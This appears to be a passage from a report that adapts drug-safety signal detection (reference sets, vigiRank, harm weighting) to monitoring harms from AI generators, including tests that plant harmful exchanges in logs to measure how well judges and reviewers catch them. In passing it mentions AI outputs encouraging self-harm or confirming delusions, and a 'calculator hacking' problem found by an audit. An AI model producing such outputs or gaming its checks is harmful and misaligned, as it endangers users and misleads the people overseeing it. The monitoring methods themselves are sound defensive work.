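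### The trouble with testing on known harms

Most reference sets contain drug reactions that doctors have known about for years. Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014) argue in *Zoo or Savannah?* that these sets are a poor test of whether a method can find new reactions, because known ones are much easier to detect.

They give the example of narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, reported with Pandemrix, a vaccine from the 2009 influenza pandemic. By June 2014, VigiBase held 752 such reports from 12 countries, and almost any method would find a signal in that many. But on 17 August 2010, when the public first heard of the problem, the database would have contained only three, all from Sweden.

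Norén and colleagues then compared the information component with the simplest possible method, which is to count the reports:

| Reference set | AUC, number of reports | AUC, information component |
|---|---|---|
| 16,811 established reactions, using data from 2013 | 0.739 | 0.622 |
| 264 emerging signals, using data from 2004 | 0.707 | 0.736 |

A plain count did much better than disproportionality on established reactions, probably because doctors readily report reactions they have read about. Disproportionality did better on signals that European regulators were only beginning to investigate. This is strong evidence that tests on established reactions can make the wrong method look better. But disproportionality's advantage on emerging signals is small. It ranks a real signal above an unrelated pair 74% of the time, compared with 71% for a plain count. Norén and colleagues sensibly recommend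 including the plain count in every such comparison.

Doctors also act differently when they know a drug can cause harm. British health records show a jump in liver problems, mostly abnormal test results, on the day patients first receive the cholesterol drug simvastatin. The drug is unlikely to have acted so fast. Doctors know that statins can affect the liver, so they probably order more tests.

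Deployers change their behaviour in the same way. Once a company knows that its image model produces pictures of undressed celebrities, it may add a complaint category, a filter and examples for its judge. If it then tests its monitoring on such pictures, it will probably get a good result but learn little about its chances of finding the next unknown failure.

One remedy is to attach a date to each harm and use only the data from before that date. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, started with 975 changes that the FDA approved to drugs' safety information in 2013. They removed reactions that were not really new or were too vague to look up, and ended with 62 real pairs. They added 75 pairs of the same drugs and harms that the product information did not link. They then scored all the pairs with the FDA's main algorithm,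 using the data available at different times:

| Reports up to | AUC |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | 0.81 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 |
| End of 2007 | 0.70 |

The algorithm could therefore separate real reactions from unrelated pairs moderately well about five years before the FDA changed the product information. The useful warning time was probably shorter, because the FDA can begin investigating up to two years before it makes a change.

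A method with a respectable AUC can also have a badly chosen threshold. Even with all the data, the median EBGM of the real reactions was 1.65. The usual threshold requires the lower bound of the EBGM to be at least 2, so at least half of these reactions would not have counted as signals. The median for the unrelated pairs was 0.59, so a lower threshold would have found many more real reactions but also raised more false alarms.

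The unrelated pairs are a weakness of all these tests. Harpaz and colleagues checked only that the product information did not mention the reaction. If one of the 75 pairs is a real but undiscovered reaction, the test will count a correct detection as a false positive.

### Published signals that nobody checked

Anyone can download the FDA's reports and look for signals, and many academics do. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) investigated what happened to signals that academics had published. They found disproportionality studies that together reported 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. In June 2023 they searched for later research on each suspected reaction, by topic and among papers that cited the original study.

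They found no study that confirmed any of the 56 suspected reactions. One of these was miscarriage with antiviral drugs, and a later study that followed patients found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but none of those papers tested the suspected reaction in detail.

Some of the 56 signals may still have been real, because Loke and colleagues could not see what regulators and drug companies had investigated privately, and researchers had had only about two years to follow up the latest signals. But an earlier review of 63 published case reports by Loke and colleagues gave a similar result. After almost six years, 52 of the suspected reactions had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three.

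Loke and colleagues blame many false positives on how easy disproportionality analysis is to do. The data are free, online calculators give results in seconds, and a researcher can make hundreds of comparisons and write up the striking ones. They also cite a review in which 40% of disproportionality studies used causal language in their abstract or conclusion.

In response, an international group produced READUS-PV, a checklist of what to report when publishing a disproportionality analysis. Experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on the items through a Delphi process, which collects opinions over several rounds. A checklist could fix some common omissions. For example, 32 of the 100 studies in a review that Hammad and colleagues cite did not state the threshold for a signal.

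But a well-reported analysis can still be wrong. Hammad and colleagues point out that the checklist cannot supply missing medical histories or the number of people who took a drug, and that nobody has yet shown that it reduces false alarms. They want regulators to lead a consortium that would set standards for validating and sharing signals. All four work for Takeda, a drug company with an interest in fewer published alarms. Restricting publication would also make it harder for outsiders to challenge a company or regulator that had overlooked a harm.

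Deployers could avoid this neglect by giving every signal an owner, a deadline and a recorded outcome. After a year, they would know what share of their signals proved real. They would also have the start of their own reference set, including the date when staff first suspected each harm.

### vigiRank

Before investigating a drug signal in depth, reviewers have to check that it is new and that the reports behind it are convincing. Cutroneo and colleagues call this step validation. It takes time, so the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed vigiRank, a program that uses some of the same criteria to rank drug-event pairs so that people know which to read first.

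The centre's researchers fitted a statistical model to the 264 emerging signals that Norén and colleagues used and 5,280 pairs with no known link. They offered the model a long list of features that might distinguish the two groups, and it selected five. The last column of this table suggests equivalents for complaints about a generator:

| Feature | How vigiRank measures it | Equivalent for a generator |
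|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality | Whether the pair has more reports than expected, overall or in a subgroup | The same, by version or preset |
| Report quality | Number of nearly complete reports | Complaints that staff can match to a log |
| Recency | Number of reports from the last three years | Complaints about the current version |
| Geographic spread | Number of countries with more reports than expected | Number of unconnected accounts |
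| Narrative | Number of reports with a written account | Complaints with the full conversation |

Additional reports count for less and less, so that drugs with thousands of reports do not fill the top of the list. The program adds up the points for the five features, starting from −3.45, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))**

Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, give an invented example with eight reports about one drug-event pair. Three reports are nearly complete, three are recent and three have narratives. The pair is reported disproportionately often, and four countries have more reports of it than expected. The total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19.

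The score is useful for ranking, but it is not the probability that the drug causes the harm. In the data used to fit the model, one pair in 21 was a genuine signal, and the share among all pairs in VigiBase is probably much lower.

Disproportionality has a surprisingly small effect on the score. The lowest possible score is 0.011, a pair with only disproportionality scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34. Disproportionality about doubles the minimum odds, and the other four features together multiply them by a further 22.

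### How much vigiRank helped

On the data used to develop it, vigiRank had a cross-validated AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.736 for disproportionality alone. Caster and colleagues later tested it in the centre's real work. In May 2014, staff ranked pairs by vigiRank score and assessed them from the top down. The researchers compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff had assessed every pair whose information component passed the usual threshold for the first time:

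| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 194 | 1,592 |
| Pairs that experts then examined in depth | 18 | 215 |
| Signals that the centre sent to its member countries | 6 | 19 |
| Signals per 100 pairs assessed | 3.1 | 1.2 |

With vigiRank, staff assessed about 32 pairs for each signal, instead of 84. This saving is valuable if it is real, but the estimate is based on only six signals. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1.05 to 6.4 times, and with one fewer signal the difference would not have been statistically significant.

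The comparison may also overstate vigiRank's advantage. Staff reviewed pairs from the top of its list, but with the older method they had reviewed every pair that passed the threshold, however narrowly. The older method might also have done better if they had ranked those pairs and reviewed only the top-ranked ones. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods, although Caster and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result. Nobody reviewed the pairs near the bottom of vigiRank's list, so the test does not show how many signals it missed.

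Ranking seems likely to miss some genuine signals. In the earlier test, one of the lowest-ranked genuine signals linked the HIV drug nelfinavir to erythema multiforme, a skin reaction. Five reports described patients who recovered after stopping the drug, which is evidence a doctor would want to see. The researchers considered recovery as a feature, but the final model did not include it. Such misses are another reason to read a random sample of low-ranked complaints.

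Caster and colleagues advise other organisations to refit the model to their own data. A new deployer will have too few past failures to do this. It could start with a much simpler rule, such as ranking complaints by the number of unconnected accounts with a confirmed log, and adjust the rule as outcomes accumulate.

### What a deployer should rank

vigiRank measures only the strength of the evidence. For the 2014 test, the centre dealt with severity and novelty by restricting the list beforehand to serious reactions and to drugs that had first appeared in its database within the last five years. A deployer can measure more than this:

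| Factor | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Has a person confirmed the harm? | Complaints matched to logs |
| Rate | How many harms occur per million outputs? | Graded samples |
| Exposure | How many outputs could be affected each day? | Usage logs |
| Severity | How bad is one case? | A weight that people choose |
| Reproducibility | How often does the harm recur on replay? | Replays of the logged request |
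| Novelty | Is the failure new, or a known one getting worse? | A list of known failures |
| Ease of repair | How much harm would a week's work prevent? | Engineers' estimates |

It would be a mistake to combine all seven into one score, because they help with different decisions. Strength of evidence and novelty mostly determine what to investigate. Once the deployer has confirmed a harm, the size of the problem is:

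**harm per day = exposure × rate × severity weight**

Ranking a signal requires both its failure rate and its exposure, meaning the number of outputs produced. For example, a preset that fails one time in ten and makes 1,000 videos a day would cause 100 harms a day, the same number as a main product that fails one time in a million and makes 100 million outputs a day. Someone who sees only the rates would think the preset is far worse, and someone who sees only the usage figures might ignore it.

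Reproducibility is mainly useful for diagnosis and repair, so the deployer should not dismiss a logged harm just because replays fail to reproduce it.

Novelty is hard to judge. Cutroneo and colleagues ask to whom a drug reaction has to be new, since regulators may have listed a reaction that a doctor has never seen. Similarly, a failure may be new to a toy company but familiar to the developer of the model it uses. They also warn that product information may describe a reaction in different words from the database. A deployer could likewise record the same failure as "nudity" in one list and "inappropriate imagery" in another.

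### Three harms and their weights

Suppose that reviewers have confirmed three kinds of harm in a random sample of one million outputs. The deployer gives a minor error, such as a wrong date, a weight of 1 and sets the other weights by comparison:

| Harm | Cases per million outputs | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sexualised images of real people | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
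| Encouragement of self-harm | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Ranking the harms by score exactly reverses their order by frequency. A team that started with the most common harm would work on wrong dates before outputs that encourage self-harm.

However, the order depends on the weights, which no experiment can determine. A weight of 10,000 means the deployer considers one encouragement of self-harm as bad as 10,000 minor errors. Someone who thinks that most such replies do no lasting damage might choose 1,000. Encouragement of self-harm would then tie with minor errors at 1,000, and sexualised images would move to the top. Both rankings use the same data, so a deployer that publishes only the order hides how much it depends on the chosen weights.

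The deployer should therefore state the weights and find the values at which the ranking changes. With the other weights fixed, encouragement of self-harm ranks first if its weight is above 3,000 and last if its weight is below 1,000. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above 3,000.

It also helps to ask several people for weights separately. Suppose five people assign weights of 500, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 to encouragement of self-harm. Encouragement of self-harm ranks first for three of them, and sexualised images rank first for the other two. Minor errors never rank first, so the team can leave them until later while it argues about self-harm and sexualised images.

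The rates are uncertain as well, and the rarest harm has the least certain rate. One case in a million outputs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.025 and 5.6 per million, so the score for encouragement of self-harm could be between 250 and 56,000. The interval for sexualised images is narrower, from about 1,400 to 5,500. Before relying on this ranking, the deployer should grade more of the conversations in which self-harm is likely to come up.

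Ease of repair may then change the order of work. Suppose engineers can prevent 90% of the sexualised images by switching off one preset, which takes a week, while retraining the model to prevent half the encouragement of self-harm would take 20 weeks. Switching off the preset removes 2,700 points in a week. Retraining removes 5,000 points, but at an average of only 250 a week. It makes sense to switch off the preset first, since this delays the more important repair by only a week. If different people can do the two jobs, both can start immediately.

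A score can also make a terrible harm look acceptable if it is rare enough. Drug safety analysts have a category, designated medical events, for rare, serious conditions that are often caused by drugs. A deployer could keep a similar short list of harms, such as encouraging suicide or sexualising a child, and investigate every confirmed case whatever its score.

### Planting known harms

A deployer can test its monitoring without waiting for the next real failure, by secretly adding harmful examples to the logs and measuring how many its staff find. The test would work like this:

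1. People outside the monitoring team collect or write harmful exchanges, including kinds that the judge has never seen.
2. They insert the exchanges into the logs, without showing them to users, and keep a secret list.
3. They add some harmless exchanges that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.
4. The monitoring team works as usual.
5. The testers record which examples the judge flagged, which ones reviewers confirmed, and when someone recognised a pattern.
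6. They remove the planted examples before anyone calculates a harm rate.

Suppose, with invented results, that the testers plant 20 examples of each of three harms among the outputs that the judge grades:

| Planted harm | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by reviewers | Days until staff saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude pictures of real people | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Encouragement of self-harm in long conversations | 11 | 10 | 9 |
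| Confirmation of a delusion | 6 | 1 | Never |

The judge missed 14 of the 20 delusions, and reviewers then dismissed five of the six it had flagged. Solving the problem would require both a better judge and better instructions for the reviewers. The numbers are still rough, since finding 11 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 32% to 77%.

This version of the test leaves out sampling, which can cause the longest delays. Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day and grades a random 200,000 of them. A harm that occurs once in a million outputs happens 100 times a day, but enters the graded sample only once every five days on average. If the judge catches 90% of the sampled cases and staff wait for three before they investigate, the average delay is about 17 days, and about 1,700 harmful outputs will have reached users by then. To test the whole process, testers have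 to plant examples in the full logs, at a realistic rate, before the deployer draws its sample.

Planted examples can be easier to find than real ones, because testers may write obvious harms or leave signs such as a missing account history. A deployer could instead plant real exchanges from past cases, which are more convincing, if the users agree. Real exchanges matter most for delusions, since it is hard to invent a believable conversation of several hundred messages. Some material, such as sexualised images of children, should never be created to test a filter.

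Some experiments in earlier sections used parts of this approach. Anthropic tested only whether Clio sorted invented conversations correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured how long the alarm took after a planned change, but the resulting errors were common. Williams and colleagues checked whether their audit could have found calculator hacking before release, but OpenAI already knew of the problem. None of these experiments tested whether a company's staff would notice a rare harm and act on it.

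The test by Williams and colleagues resembles the dated reference sets for drugs, and any deployer with old logs could run a similar one. For each failure it eventually discovered, the deployer would run its current monitoring on the logs from before the discovery and see how much sooner the monitoring would have raised an alarm. These failures are real, which is an advantage over planted ones. But the method covers only failures that somebody found, so it cannot show what share of all failures the monitoring would catch.

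Deployers can test their complaint channels with even fewer resources. An employee could write to the support team from an ordinary account, describe psychological harm as Allan Brooks did, and offer the transcripts. The deployer would then count the days until the message reaches someone who can act on it.
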